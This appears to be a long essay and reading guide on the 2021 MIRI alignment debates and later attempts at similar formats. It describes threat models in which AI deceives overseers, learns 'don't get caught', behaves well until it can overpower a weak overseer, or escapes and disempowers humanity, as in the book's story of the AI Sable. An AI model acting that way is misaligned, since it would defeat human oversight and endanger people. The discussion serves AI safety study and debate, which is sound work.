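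An essay would have left out some of the transcripts' most informative moments. On 14 September, Ngo imagined someone whose sense of honour makes them turn down money. Yudkowsky replied that "you" could see honour as a way of steering towards a destination. He meant an outside observer, but Ngo thought "you" meant the honourable person, and objected that people often don't see their principles like that. They took twelve minutes to discover the misunderstanding. Someone writing up the debate would naturally have removed it, and readers would not have seen how easily two experts could mistake a point about how a mind works for a point about what that mind notices.

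The raw log also preserves changes in confidence. Yudkowsky typed that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on sale. Sixteen minutes later, he said he wasn't confident that AI would fail to raise economic growth dramatically before the world ended. In a note of 14 November, he called the first remark incautious and suggested weaker wording, such as "would very tentatively guess". In a November note on the second, he said he had understated his confidence. Readers can compare the versions and see how far his live chat statements might be from his considered view, in either direction.

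These are good reasons to publish the raw logs, but not to leave out a guide. The commenter who gave up on the first log couldn't learn from the misunderstandings in the second. MIRI's index has a short summary of each log, but that doesn't help a reader who gets lost partway through.

### How to read them

Yudkowsky wished that both speakers had stated their positions first, so readers could begin with a separate account of each side. For its own side, MIRI's index page recommends Soares's September 2021 comments on a report about power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and describes them as a good distillation of what MIRI's leaders thought. For the other side, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022) is an interview with Ngo about his own account of AGI risk and about the debate. Newcomers can leave the books on MIRI's list for later if they know what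 the speakers mean by pivotal act, consequentialism and corrigibility.

After that, it makes sense to follow one pair of speakers at a time.

1. In the first log, start near the end with Soares's notes of 12 September, which explain what Yudkowsky was trying to get across. Then read the chats of 5 and 8 September.
2. Read Bensinger's simplified dialogue in the comments on the second log before the log itself, because the session changes subject so often. Anyone who is mainly interested in AI can skip from 13:03 to 13:55, where the speakers argue about predictions and utility theory. The part from 14:23 onwards, with the strawberries, is more concrete.
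3. Go straight to Ngo's paper and then to the log of 4 October, leaving out the takeoff debates in between. Rice's reconstruction of Ngo's case is worth reading before the paper, which never sets out its argument in one place.
4. Treat takeoff as a separate debate. Read Christiano's article "Takeoff Speeds" first, because the opening log consists largely of Yudkowsky's reactions to it.
5. Leave Shah and Yudkowsky until last. Write a few sentences on what Yudkowsky and Ngo each believe before looking at Shah's draft, then compare both with the corrections.

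A speaker who seems to dodge a question may still answer it, so it is worth reading another fifteen or twenty minutes of chat before deciding. Yudkowsky's answer about strawberries, for example, took sixteen minutes.

Abstract passages are easier to follow with an example in mind. In the March thread, Habryka quoted Feynman's description of how he did this when mathematicians told him a theorem. Feynman would imagine a ball, change its colour or give it hair as they added conditions, and then check whether the theorem was true of the result. For technical papers, another commenter recommended the slower method of stopping after every sentence to write down or sketch an example of what it seems to be about. Few people will do that for the whole series, but it is manageable for Soares's notes.

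## How the participants later judged the exchanges

By March 2022, Ngo no longer thought that more debate with Yudkowsky would help. In MIRI's question thread, Vaniver quoted a passage in which Ngo looked back on their discussions. Ngo didn't find Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but thought Yudkowsky based more on them than they could support. He thought their different attitudes to high-level abstractions had limited everything else they discussed, and that the same thing had happened in Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. He suggested that people try to inhabit Yudkowsky's view deeply enough to rederive his conclusions, then explain them in new ways that might produce clearer cruxes.

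### Ngo's second thoughts about predictions

Ngo had already revised his side of the argument about abstractions in the online comments on the September debate. Shah and Yudkowsky reprint those comments at the start of their log. In them, Yudkowsky told Ngo that he was treating probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity as the same kind of thing. Newton's theory describes the world and earned trust by predicting an unseen planet, Neptune, while probability theory is a tool for reasoning. Yudkowsky thought that asking for a similar prediction from probability theory was like asking Newton to show what calculus had achieved before letting him apply it to the planets. He said the right question was how anyone knows that a real thing comes close to the abstraction.

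Ngo replied that he first had to ask whether the abstraction made sense. When Yudkowsky told him that something was a prediction of consequentialism, he felt much as he would if the investor George Soros told him that it followed from "reflexivity", Soros's theory that people's beliefs about markets change the markets. He couldn't tell whether the idea was a precise concept or an evocative metaphor. A full explanation would have been the best way to find out, and asking for impressive advance predictions was his backup plan.

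This is a better argument than the one he made in September. A theory can be useful without making novel predictions, as Yudkowsky said, but if its supporters can fit it to any outcome, a listener learns nothing from hearing that it fits this one.

It also explains why Ngo recommended rederiving the view. In their last session, on 4 October, Yudkowsky had described a dilemma about giving specifics: publishing his theory of how to build AGI would harm the world if the theory was true, and no sound argument could rest on it if it was false. Anyone who wanted the full abstraction would therefore have to rebuild it. Ngo said in another comment that he might write down his own best understanding of consequentialism when he had a few spare days.

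### Christiano on why every future sounds unlikely

Vaniver quoted Ngo and asked why Yudkowsky's remarks seemed to come from one coherent picture of the world, while other people often seemed to say things that were merely not absurd. Perhaps the others had equally complete pictures but described them less well. Perhaps they really thought differently, or perhaps Yudkowsky's models were as narrow as anyone's and he trusted them further.

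Ngo answered that other people will look like this to you if they know less than you do, but also if you are overconfident, so you can't tell from the impression which is true. He thought the positions were reversed when Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to forecast the next decade of machine learning. Vaniver agreed that Christiano was the one willing to be specific there, but thought Yudkowsky was only disclaiming special knowledge.

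Vaniver's main example was an exchange about politics. Ngo had suggested ways that governments might handle AI, and Yudkowsky had told him to notice how much political history books differ from what people hope for when they imagine politics going well. Ngo said in the thread that history books of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind would also leave out "and then we survived the cold war".

Christiano attributed most of the difference to style and guessed at the rest. He thinks about the future by imagining many different courses it could take, roughly at random, and starting again when he notices an inconsistency. He thought Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold across all these futures, and objects that a future is improbable when someone describes one that breaks a regularity. The other person already knew it was improbable, because any future described in detail is, and can't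 see why this one is worse than the rest.

Someone might imagine that a leak in Geneva in 2030 leads the AI companies to share their safety research. Everyone would agree that the leak probably won't happen in Geneva or in 2030. Yudkowsky might instead object that companies never share such research under competition, but "that's unlikely" could express either objection. Christiano added that asking people for their mainline doesn't solve this, because a mainline is itself a collection of individually improbable futures. His guess fits much of the logs, including Yudkowsky's and Ngo's trouble over what would count as a miracle.

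### Shah and Soares on mainlines

Shah replied to Vaniver that his statements did come from a complete view, but that this view was a probability distribution, which did not treat a 5% possibility as impossible. He said an ideal reasoner keeps a list of hypotheses and changes their weights as evidence comes in. Talking only about a mainline sounded to him like throwing away all but one of those hypotheses.

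Vaniver then defined a mainline as the hypothesis with more weight than any other, even if that weight is small, and compared it to a start-up's business plan. Founders don't expect events to follow the plan exactly, but they benefit from writing one in which the whole company works. Shah said that by that definition he had sometimes spoken from his mainline, and otherwise from one of his ten most likely futures.

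Shah also thought he had answered every request for a concrete example. When they discussed the scheme in which two AIs argue before a human judge, Yudkowsky wanted so much detail that Shah described a "stupidly inefficient" version instead of the one he expected people to use. Readers who judge Shah's optimism by that passage are therefore judging it by a simplified version of the scheme.

Shah and Vaniver misunderstood each other over a thought experiment too. Shah had said that if overseers had unlimited ability to understand an AI, they could re-engineer it to be safe. Vaniver took this as a claim about how the future could go well and listed ways it might not. Overseers might see that the AI could cure cancer and never check whether it would let people build other AIs later. Someone might steal the code before the overseers had fixed it. Shah had meant only that such oversight would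 solve the technical problem. He normally used the example against people who say that a malicious superintelligence can defeat any kind of oversight.

Soares thought Shah had misidentified the complaint about mainlines. He accepted that people can keep several futures in mind, but worried that they describe futures by their features and lose track of which features exclude each other. If someone says they can picture a number that is both even and odd, showing Soares that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't help. They have to produce one number that is both. Soares said he had almost never seen anyone visibly try to do this for a hopeful AGI future, and he asked Shah to describe one to Yudkowsky in great detail the next time the two talked.

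He then asked Ngo, Christiano and Shah for a story "full of implausibly concrete details" in which things go well. He especially wanted to know who would use the first AGIs, for what, and what would stop anyone from using one disastrously. He had made a similar request on 4 October, when he offered to beep whenever Ngo became too vague.

Shah replied with a document he had written a couple of years earlier, probably in one sitting. He still endorsed the gist of what it says about organisations and how they would use AI. But it mostly covers the period before any system could kill everyone, and it barely discusses how intelligence works, which he thought was the real disagreement. A commenter objected that in Shah's story, good tools for inspecting an AI would just show that it planned to kill everyone, and nobody would know how to fix it. Shah agreed that the document didn't address this.

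Yudkowsky had made this objection to Shah's examples in November. Shah could be concrete about institutions and tools, as Soares wanted, and still leave out the disputed step.

### Whether combining features makes people too hopeful

Vaniver and Shah's examples with whole numbers came out of this dispute. They show how much of Soares's worry follows from arithmetic alone.

Someone who treats features as independent calculates that 25% of numbers are both even and odd, when none are, and that 12.5% are both even and divisible by four, when 25% are.

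In the first case, the true share could have been anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how the features are related, and 25% is the midpoint. In the second, it could have been anywhere from 0% to 25%, and 12.5% is again the midpoint, so neither estimate is skewed towards optimism.

Vaniver inferred that such estimates bias people towards believing a solution exists, because an engineer usually wants to know whether any design has all the features on a list. Someone who thinks a quarter of numbers are both even and odd will expect to find one after checking about four, but none exist. An underestimate doesn't cause this mistake, since someone who thinks only 12.5% of numbers are both even and divisible by four will still conclude, correctly, that such numbers exist.

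Vaniver had made this mistake with Arrow's theorem, which proves that no system for combining voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Each condition seemed easy to satisfy, so Vaniver didn't believe the theorem until trying to write out a complete voting rule.

Shah said he was asking a different question. He started with a particular proposal, listed the conditions that would have to be true of the world for it to work, and estimated the chance that all of them were true. One condition might be that a large collection of rules of thumb can reach human-level intelligence. Some conditions make each other more likely and others less likely, so he saw no reason to expect his errors to lean towards optimism.

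Shah agreed that making such an estimate and then running a search would introduce a bias. Ten independent schemes that each have a 10% chance of working give a 65% chance that at least one works, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.65. If all ten depend on the same fact about the world, the chance is still only 10%. Shah said he didn't reason as though he could solve alignment by thinking of ten such schemes.

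Earlier in the thread, Vaniver had argued that even one feature left free to vary could let someone believe in a 5% chance of doom when the true chance was 100%. Shah agreed that, other things being equal, a model with fewer free features is better. But he said you can predict which way the extra freedom will mislead someone only if you assume they already lean one way. Shah knew Yudkowsky thought he leaned towards optimism, and he disagreed.

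Each was right about their own question, but Vaniver's worry still partly applies to Shah's method. Researchers drop the proposals that look hopeless and work on the ones that look good, and some of those will look good only because nobody has noticed a conflict between their parts. This is a reason to rate the remaining proposals somewhat lower, but it doesn't determine how much lower, and Shah's and Yudkowsky's estimates were very far apart.

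### Who finds the flaws

Vaniver also worried that people kept proposing solutions and "pushing the work to Eliezer" of finding their flaws. Vaniver compared these people to programmers who invent their own encryption, ask an expert to break it, and come back with another version without learning that encryption is hard.

Shah objected that this wasn't what happened. He said he tries to break his own proposals and usually doesn't ask Yudkowsky, because he doesn't expect a useful answer and, until then, hadn't expected any answer. He also tends to disagree with the problems Yudkowsky does diagnose. He expected Christiano and Ngo to say the same. Vaniver withdrew the suggestion that they relied on Yudkowsky or accepted his objections, and named *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Christiano's group, as a great example of people breaking their own proposals. Vaniver still thought Yudkowsky was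 right about many of the problems he identified.

MIRI set up the conversations to examine its disagreements with the other participants, and the format put Yudkowsky in every log. The logs therefore consist largely of other people offering ideas and Yudkowsky explaining why they fail. Shah's reply matters because readers could easily mistake this pattern for how the field works.

In the same thread, Shah described his own plan without the term "pivotal act". He hoped researchers would find a method of aligning AI that was cheap compared with the cost of making it capable, that nearly everyone would use it, and that regulation would cover the rest. He expected Yudkowsky to reply that this was a pivotal act that depended on magically cheap alignment. Shah thought the main question was whether such a method exists. That depends on how strong human oversight has to be before an AI does what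 its overseers intended, which he considered an unknown fact about the world.

### Yudkowsky's list and Christiano's reply

On 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of more than forty reasons to expect disaster. He wrote in the introduction that he had tried several times to produce a well-organised list and failed, because readers have different reasons for hope and each wants a different point addressed first. He had given up and published a badly organised one. These remarks are the closest he came in 2022 to a general verdict on explaining his views. He didn't present the list as a response to the conversations, but the same difficulty had led him to object when Shah wrote about his "main argument".

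Yudkowsky also wrote that reading the list could not make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that required the ability to write it from scratch, without prompting. Ngo had hoped that people could work their way to Yudkowsky's conclusions by thinking from within his view, but Yudkowsky was looking for people who would have reached them without him.

Christiano replied on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, also written as lists. He agreed that AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, and that this could happen soon, before experts agreed that the danger was real. He thought Yudkowsky confused the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt with the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments before it. He expected AI to help with alignment research well before it became catastrophically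 dangerous, and he thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided.

Christiano also rejected the suggestion that nobody else could have written such a list. He wrote that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* described at least ten difficulties as serious as Yudkowsky's technical ones, and that about half of them were the same. Shah had made a similar complaint in March. Christiano thought Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but stated his conclusions far more confidently than his arguments justified.

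Most of these disagreements appear in the logs. Shah had asked Yudkowsky in November whether people could learn from AIs they still controlled, and Ngo had spent September discussing whether AI could help with alignment. A reader can find each of the disagreements in Christiano's post in a few minutes. The conversations may have helped him write it, but he presented it as a partial response to Yudkowsky's list, not as a result of the conversations.

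Christiano remained much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky after the conversations. In *My views on "doom"*, published in April 2023, he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

### Ngo after the debates

When Filan interviewed him in March 2022, Ngo still held the view of intelligence he had set out in September. He had written in his paper that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuous spectrum, because anyone who memorises enough patterns has to start understanding them abstractly. He told Filan that AGI requires real reasoning, but that people underrate pattern recognition and that explicit reasoning may just be one kind of pattern recognition.

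Ngo also defended a vague abstraction of his own, general intelligence. He admitted that nobody could define it precisely, but compared it to energy, which people harnessed in the industrial revolution before they had an exact concept of it. Yudkowsky could have defended consequentialism the same way, but he used it to support a stronger claim, that disaster was almost certain. Ngo used general intelligence to argue only that AGI was possible and would matter a great deal.

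A few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Ngo gave another long interview, to Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He had written a paper that August, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, to explain the problem to machine-learning researchers. He summarised the danger for Wiblin in three steps. First, AIs will become able to do tasks they weren't trained for, such as running a company. Second, they will very plausibly do this by working out which actions lead to which outcomes. Third, the more powerful that reasoning is, the more closely their goals have to match what people want, because their plans might otherwise include deceiving or harming people.

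The second step is close to the claim about general search that Ngo, in 2021, had found less convincing than he expected. He seems to have partly followed his own advice to others by reaching part of Yudkowsky's conclusion through his own argument. But he didn't attribute the three steps to Yudkowsky, and he had written about the dangers of goal-directed AI in 2020, before the debates. He told Wiblin that he had turned to clarifying basic concepts because the field's thinking was less clear than he expected. He was still unsure whether the AIs that play StarCraft and Dota were planning or had only learned many rules of thumb.

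The debates connect more clearly to his work on governance. At the end of the last session, he had said his next step was to come up with concrete governance plans. By the second interview, he was on a team at OpenAI working out how countries could enforce an agreement on AI, what they should measure, and whether they could verify on the chips themselves how someone had trained a model. Yudkowsky had made him more pessimistic about politics, but he now had some hope of controlling the largest training runs. He said many people in the 1960s and 1970s had despaired of controlling nuclear weapons, and the world had somehow muddled through.

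In May 2023, Ngo developed another of his arguments in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He had told Yudkowsky that an AI might reason very well over hours or days but not over weeks. In the 2023 piece, he proposed describing an AI by the length of time over which it can compete with human experts. A "one-day AGI" beats most experts on most intellectual tasks when the experts have a day for each. The definition keeps his idea that ability comes in degrees and makes it easier to test.

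### Soares, Bensinger and the book

In July 2022, Soares wrote *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, in which he answers other researchers' hopes one by one. One section answers someone with technical intuitions like Ngo's or Shah's, and Soares warned in its heading that this was a fairly straw version. The warning was honest, and striking from someone who had moderated Ngo's debate and had asked Shah, eight months earlier, to state MIRI's view well enough to pass as a supporter. Soares had found Shah's attempt "passable", and he evidently didn't claim to have described Ngo's or Shah's views as well.

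Bensinger, who edited the logs, was the most openly enthusiastic of the group in March. He wrote in MIRI's thread that he loved the conversations and was very grateful to everyone who had taken part. He hoped readers would write summaries, preferably ones that covered a few points in depth and included the writer's own objections, rather than complete and impartial ones. But he used texts other than the logs to explain the case to newcomers. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, published in April 2023, he said he had been citing Yudkowsky's list to explain his worries, and he offered ten simpler points because the list was long and technical.

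Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar choice in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for the general public. It presents one argument in order, with parables, and its middle part tells the story of an imaginary AI called Sable that escapes its makers and destroys humanity. The story provides the kind of concrete detail that Yudkowsky had demanded from optimists. Because no opponent could interrupt, he and Soares could decide which doubts to answer and when. This format suits a wide audience better than chat logs, but readers can't see whether an informed critic would accept the answers.

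The book also shows how much Yudkowsky's hopes had changed. In September 2021, he dismissed Ngo's suggestion that governments might monitor AGI projects closely enough to cooperate, and mostly discussed using an AGI to perform a pivotal act. He had told Ngo that stopping other countries would take threats of force. In March 2023, he recommended such threats in *Time* magazine, calling for an international agreement to shut down large training runs and for governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. The book calls for a worldwide halt as well.

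Ngo and Shulman had argued with him about this, and Shulman had persuaded him that the supply of advanced chips was easier to control than he thought. In its strategy update of January 2024, MIRI gave a reason for the later proposal other than that exchange. It said that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, so the organisation would concentrate on policy and public communication. By then, ChatGPT had also made politicians and the public far more interested in AI.

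### Shah, Cotra and the participants who gave no verdict

Shah seems to have published no general verdict on the conversations after 2022, but his later work indicates which of his views he kept. He was the lead author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long Google DeepMind paper from April 2025. It assumes that AI will improve roughly continuously, without large sudden jumps. It proposes using AIs to help people supervise other AIs, including by debate, a scheme that Yudkowsky had told Shah he flatly disbelieved. It adds a second line of defence, in which developers monitor an AI and restrict its access in case it is misaligned anyway. This would limit the damage if Yudkowsky was right about the first line, but many other researchers were working on such safeguards by then, so Shah need not have got the idea from him.

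In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her reasons included the continued success of larger models and a lower estimate of what an AI would have to do to transform the world, but she didn't credit the conversations. She doesn't seem to have published an assessment of them, and neither do Karnofsky, Shulman, Tallinn or Barnes. Their silence is hard to interpret, because people seldom review old conversations in public, whether or not they learned from them.

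Ngo is the only participant who clearly credited another with raising his overall estimate of the risk. He did so in October 2021, over a point about politics. Yudkowsky credited Shulman with changing his mind on a narrower point, about chips. Christiano had agreed in advance that if he lost the Olympiad bet, he would give Yudkowsky's forecasts more weight, but an exam result decided that, not anything Yudkowsky said to him in the chats.

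## Later attempts to repeat or improve the format

In 2022, Yudkowsky held another such chat, with Scott Alexander asking the questions. When Alexander asked how they should proceed, Yudkowsky said the earlier speakers had been "very much winging it", and that Alexander had seen how well that worked. They agreed that either could edit the log before release.

Alexander and Yudkowsky got further with one confusion than Ngo and Yudkowsky usually had. Alexander began his list of questions with a comparison to children. A child punished for stealing might learn "don't steal" or only "don't get caught", and most children learn "don't steal" at least partly. He asked why Yudkowsky expected an AI to learn "don't get caught", and whether Yudkowsky thought this merely possible or overwhelmingly likely.

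Yudkowsky answered that people inherit the parts they build a conscience from, much as some animals grow thicker fur in the cold only because they inherited a way to do it. Alexander wasn't satisfied, and asked whether an engineer who copied the brain's structure and gave the copy a child's experiences would get the same result. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obviously no, but before explaining why, he checked whether Alexander agreed. Alexander had expected the answer to be yes, perhaps even tautologically.

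Within eight minutes Alexander found his mistake. He had been treating evolution and childhood as a single learning process, as in AI training, where one algorithm does both. He then dropped the subject because he needed to rethink everything he had based on that assumption.

Ngo had often asked questions without saying what he believed. Alexander said what answer he expected and admitted when he was lost, so a reader can see which explanation failed and which one worked. But he was trying to learn Yudkowsky's view rather than defend his own, so the chat was closer to a tutorial than a debate.

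### Conjecture's discussions

At the end of 2022, Conjecture, a London company working on AI safety, tried to repeat the debates. In *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*, Andrea Miotti, who organised the series, wrote that it was modelled on MIRI's successful conversations. He hoped that stating views in public would make it harder for people to change them unnoticed, that commenters would catch mistakes, and that later arguments could build on earlier ones.

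Each pair agreed on topics, with "How hard is Alignment?" as the default, then typed to each other for about two hours in a private Slack channel, with a moderator when one was available. Conjecture planned to publish a cleaned-up transcript with a summary. Participants could clarify what they had said, remove anything they thought dangerous or embarrassing, or veto publication. Miotti added the veto for people at AI laboratories, who expected their managers and press offices to scrutinise anything they said in public.

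Conjecture invited people from seven organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as some independent researchers. According to Miotti, most of those it contacted were keen, but many checked with their employers and then said they couldn't share their views publicly. He later admitted that he had overgeneralised, since people at Open Philanthropy, MIRI and the FTX Future Fund hadn't been interested at the time. Anthropic's staff had said their employer was very strict about public statements.

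Miotti described four discussions that took place, with Christiano, John Wentworth, a researcher at DeepMind and a researcher at OpenAI. Conjecture did not publish the OpenAI discussion because OpenAI strongly advised its researcher against it. The DeepMind researcher was Shah, whose transcript came out on 1 May 2023, about five months after the discussion. Miotti had said that the Wentworth discussion would appear shortly, but the series page, *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* (Miotti, 2023), lists only those with Christiano and Shah.

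Conjecture paused the project in February 2023. Participants and moderators had found the talks enjoyable and valuable, but organising them took a lot of time, and Miotti was disappointed by the resistance to publishing. He thought Conjecture didn't have enough standing in the field and encouraged someone with more standing to try. One commenter wanted a way to downvote the organisations that had refused, and guessed that nervous lawyers and personnel departments were a more likely cause than any real risk of leaking technical secrets.

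A year earlier, MIRI had published long debates with Ngo of OpenAI and Shah of DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. Conjecture published far less, although it offered speakers much more protection, including a veto. The veto can't explain why some people never took part, since they would have had even less control without it. But it does limit what readers can learn from the series, because they can't read the one discussion that an employer is known to have objected to.

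### Two hours with Christiano and two with Shah

Christiano and Shah had both debated Yudkowsky in 2021, so their Conjecture transcripts show the same people under different rules.

*Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* records a conversation on 11 December 2022 between Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, a founder of Conjecture. They had swapped lists of topics by email beforehand, and they put separate subjects in separate threads. Even so, Christiano began by guessing that Alfour knew his views better than he knew Alfour's. He had a vague sense that Alfour was very pessimistic but didn't know why.

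Christiano and Alfour spent much of the first part working out what Alfour meant by his terms. Alfour said there was a "race to the bottom", and Christiano asked whether he meant that companies would spend too little on alignment or refuse to slow down. Alfour mainly meant that money spent on alignment would rarely reach useful work, which Christiano thought had little to do with a race. When Alfour worried about predicting "phase shifts", Christiano thought first of the moment when seizing power becomes an AI's best strategy. Alfour meant a change in how an AI stores its knowledge and values, which might keep inspection tools from working.

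They did find a real disagreement. Alfour feared that a successfully aligned AI would build, or become part of, a larger, unaligned system. Christiano called this passing the buck. If the first AI is hard to align only because it can't align the second, something must make the second hard to align, and repeating the argument never explains what that is.

Alfour replied that people's aims had drifted as they moved from speech to writing to computers, and that machine learning would make such changes much faster. Christiano compared this to someone worrying, before writing was invented, that it would change what people value. He argued that the sensible course would be to leave later generations in a good position to deal with the problem. AI would speed up both the problem and the work on solving it, he said, so Alfour needed a reason to expect the problem to speed up more.

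Alfour said that he had been heading toward this point and that it felt like a crux, then noticed that they had thirty minutes left. Christiano listed the open threads, said he mostly didn't understand several of them, and restated Alfour's main worry. Alfour marked the restatement with a tick. He doubted that the remaining twenty minutes would be enough to discuss it, so they talked about how AI companies would behave instead.

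Conjecture put a summary before the transcript, something MIRI's readers had often wanted. The summary is well organised and makes the chat much easier to follow, but it gets at least one answer wrong. According to the summary, Alfour asked whether Christiano expects warning shots such as failed coup attempts, and Christiano said he does. In the chat, Christiano said he didn't think failed takeovers were that likely. He expected other prominent failures that people would find relevant, and laboratory demonstrations in which an AI behaves well until it can overpower a weak overseer.

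Shah's discussion was with Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, and had an active moderator, Akash Wasil. They chose to discuss the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. In the transcript, *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (Jimenez, 2023), Shah asked for a definition at the outset. Leahy gave reasons to expect a sharp left turn, and Shah suggested that they would reach their cruxes faster if Leahy just defined the term.

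Wasil did most of what Rice had wanted from Soares. He suggested possible cruxes, warned Shah and Leahy when ten minutes remained, and questioned Shah in a side thread while Leahy was typing. He also restated Shah's position using the word "gradually" and asked how accurate the restatement was. Shah said he couldn't tell without a definition of "gradually", since he did eventually expect something like a singularity.

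Wasil's most useful question was how likely each of them thought AI was to escape control and disempower humanity. Leahy said 90%, and Shah said less likely than not. Wasil remarked that they seemed to agree on most points so far but still had very different estimates. Shah said this was pretty common and that he had run into the same gap with Yudkowsky.

They also lost time to an example. Leahy imagined a language model that sometimes writes "lilac" when it should write "violet", and said that spotting such a fault doesn't mean anyone can fix it. Shah treated this as a practical problem and eventually asked what the lilac problem was and whether Leahy had tried further training. Leahy said the example was hypothetical and that he wanted a method guaranteed to work even in cases nobody had checked. Shah didn't think that was the right standard for judging progress, and cared instead about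 whether developers could correct a model that behaved badly when it knew how to behave well. Leahy called this a crux he would really like to discuss more, and the session ended.

### LessWrong's Debates

On 1 April 2023, LessWrong announced a feature for holding debates on the site. Ruby (2023), in *\[New LW Feature\] "Debates"*, wrote that the conversations had inspired the team to build it. MIRI had held the conversations mostly on Discord and then laboriously "shoehorned" them into LessWrong's editor. The feature let people write a debate on the site itself, either live or in private for later editing and publication. Readers could comment beside individual messages and see on the front page how many new messages had appeared since their last visit.

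The date made readers suspicious, as did the choice of debaters, the language models GPT-4 and Claude+. Ruby told them to argue about AI safety via debate, the scheme that Shah had defended to Yudkowsky, and assigned Claude+ the optimistic side. By its third message, Claude+ was calling GPT-4's arguments very persuasive, and Ruby remarked that this was suspiciously quick. The demonstration later included a sea shanty, an AI that turns the world into a pineapple plantation, and a wedding between the two models.

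The feature was real, although its demonstration was a joke. Some commenters asked whether it existed, and one of them found a working option for subscribing to a debate.

Another commenter objected to the name, arguing that a debate splits people into camps and makes them want to win. A defender of the feature replied that it was meant to reduce that, and agreed that "dialogue" would be a better name. When LessWrong opened the tool to all users in October 2023, it called the results Dialogues.

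### Dialogues

Participants write a Dialogue in an editor modelled on Google Docs, where they can see what the others are typing. *Announcing Dialogues* explains that someone may start drafting a reply before the other person has finished, as long as they let the other person publish first. Editing a partner's words creates a suggestion, which the partner can accept or reject.

This format addresses two practical faults of the 2021 logs. Speakers no longer have to reply to one message while another they haven't seen is on its way, so editors have less need to rearrange the text. Speakers also control the wording of their own messages, and Christiano might have welcomed the same control in Conjecture's summary.

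The advice to users addressed other complaints. Habryka recommended publishing after three or four substantial exchanges and adding more later if people were interested, so that a Dialogue wouldn't grow too long. The team suggested opening with either a position or some questions. Yudkowsky and Ngo had run into difficulty in 2021 because one arrived with guesses and the other with questions, so this suggestion is less helpful than it sounds.

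Habryka also offered to discuss the basic case for AI risk slowly, with hardly any references to existing explanations, and to spend five to ten hours on a good Dialogue. Newcomers to the logs had had trouble with such references. One person who replied thought the conversation would work better if the two participants' views weren't too far apart at the start. That would make the Dialogue easier to write but less like the debates MIRI had arranged.

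Several readers wanted conversations that could branch. One complained that the format was much like chatting on Discord and planning to publish later. Another pointed out that a tree of replies is also a problem, because people often want to answer several branches at once. Separate threads had helped Christiano and Alfour somewhat, but somebody still had to remember which ones were open.

LessWrong users have also used the format for more than debate. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, Habryka questions Wentworth about his work to decide whether to fund it, and publishes the conversation so that others can learn from it too. The funding decision gives Habryka a practical reason to find out exactly what Wentworth means. Neither of them has to win an argument, and a reader who knows little about Wentworth's research can start from the same place as Habryka.

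It is hard for anyone outside the team to tell how much people have used the feature, or whether the format was still in regular use by 2026. The team had run only about ten Dialogues when it opened the tool to everyone, and LessWrong doesn't seem to have published a count since. The Effective Altruism Forum introduced its own version that November for a week of debates about donations. By March 2024, a user was explaining to others that they now had to start a Dialogue from someone's profile page instead of using the main menu button described in the announcement. The team may have been promoting the feature less by then.

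### Matching people who might talk

Before the end of 2023, LessWrong's team tried to help users find conversation partners. In *New LessWrong feature*, the developer leading the work guessed that many important conversations weren't happening because finding a partner, a topic and a format takes effort. Users could tick the names of people they would like to talk to, and the site notified them only if the interest was mutual. To help them choose, it listed the people they had upvoted most often, along with how often they agreed. Matched pairs then received a short form with suggested topics, mostly from a poll in which users had said what they disagreed about.

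Readers quickly found reasons why this might not work. Two didn't want to tick any names because they had no topics of their own, though they would talk to almost anyone who did. Another, who sometimes held back from messaging people for fear of annoying them, thought the secrecy was a mistake, since the site was now sending notifications that didn't say who was interested or why. Someone else asked why users had to choose a person before a subject. The site also matched people with themselves at first, which a developer promised to fix.

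One commenter found that all their top matches knew far more than they did, and said they would never message them for fear of distracting them from alignment research. The newcomers in the March 2022 thread had learned most by asking experts, who had set aside time to answer, but this commenter had no similar sign that their matches in the private system would welcome questions.

### Proposals and conference trials

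The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proposes a more ambitious format in *Better debates*, which he describes as armchair speculation and not tested advice. Debaters would meet several times, and between meetings they would collect evidence, reconsider and practise stating the other side's view. Each would bring a "second", a knowledgeable ally who could make certain points or look things up. Some helpers would check facts, define terms and keep a visible map of the argument. Others would point out evasions, keep track of topics set aside for later and ask the debaters to paraphrase each other.

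The 2021 conversations already had some of this. Ngo and Yudkowsky met repeatedly, and Shulman supplied facts about chip-making that changed Yudkowsky's mind. But Soares had to do nearly all the other jobs alone, and the speakers didn't always cooperate. More helpers would have caught more misunderstandings, but they couldn't have made Yudkowsky paraphrase a view he found painful to type.

Benson-Tilsen suggested practising on questions that data can settle, such as whether to take a particular dietary supplement. Once the methods had proved useful, organisers would move on to abstract disputes and finally to big controversies, such as AI policy. MIRI and Conjecture had both started with a big controversy instead of working up to one.

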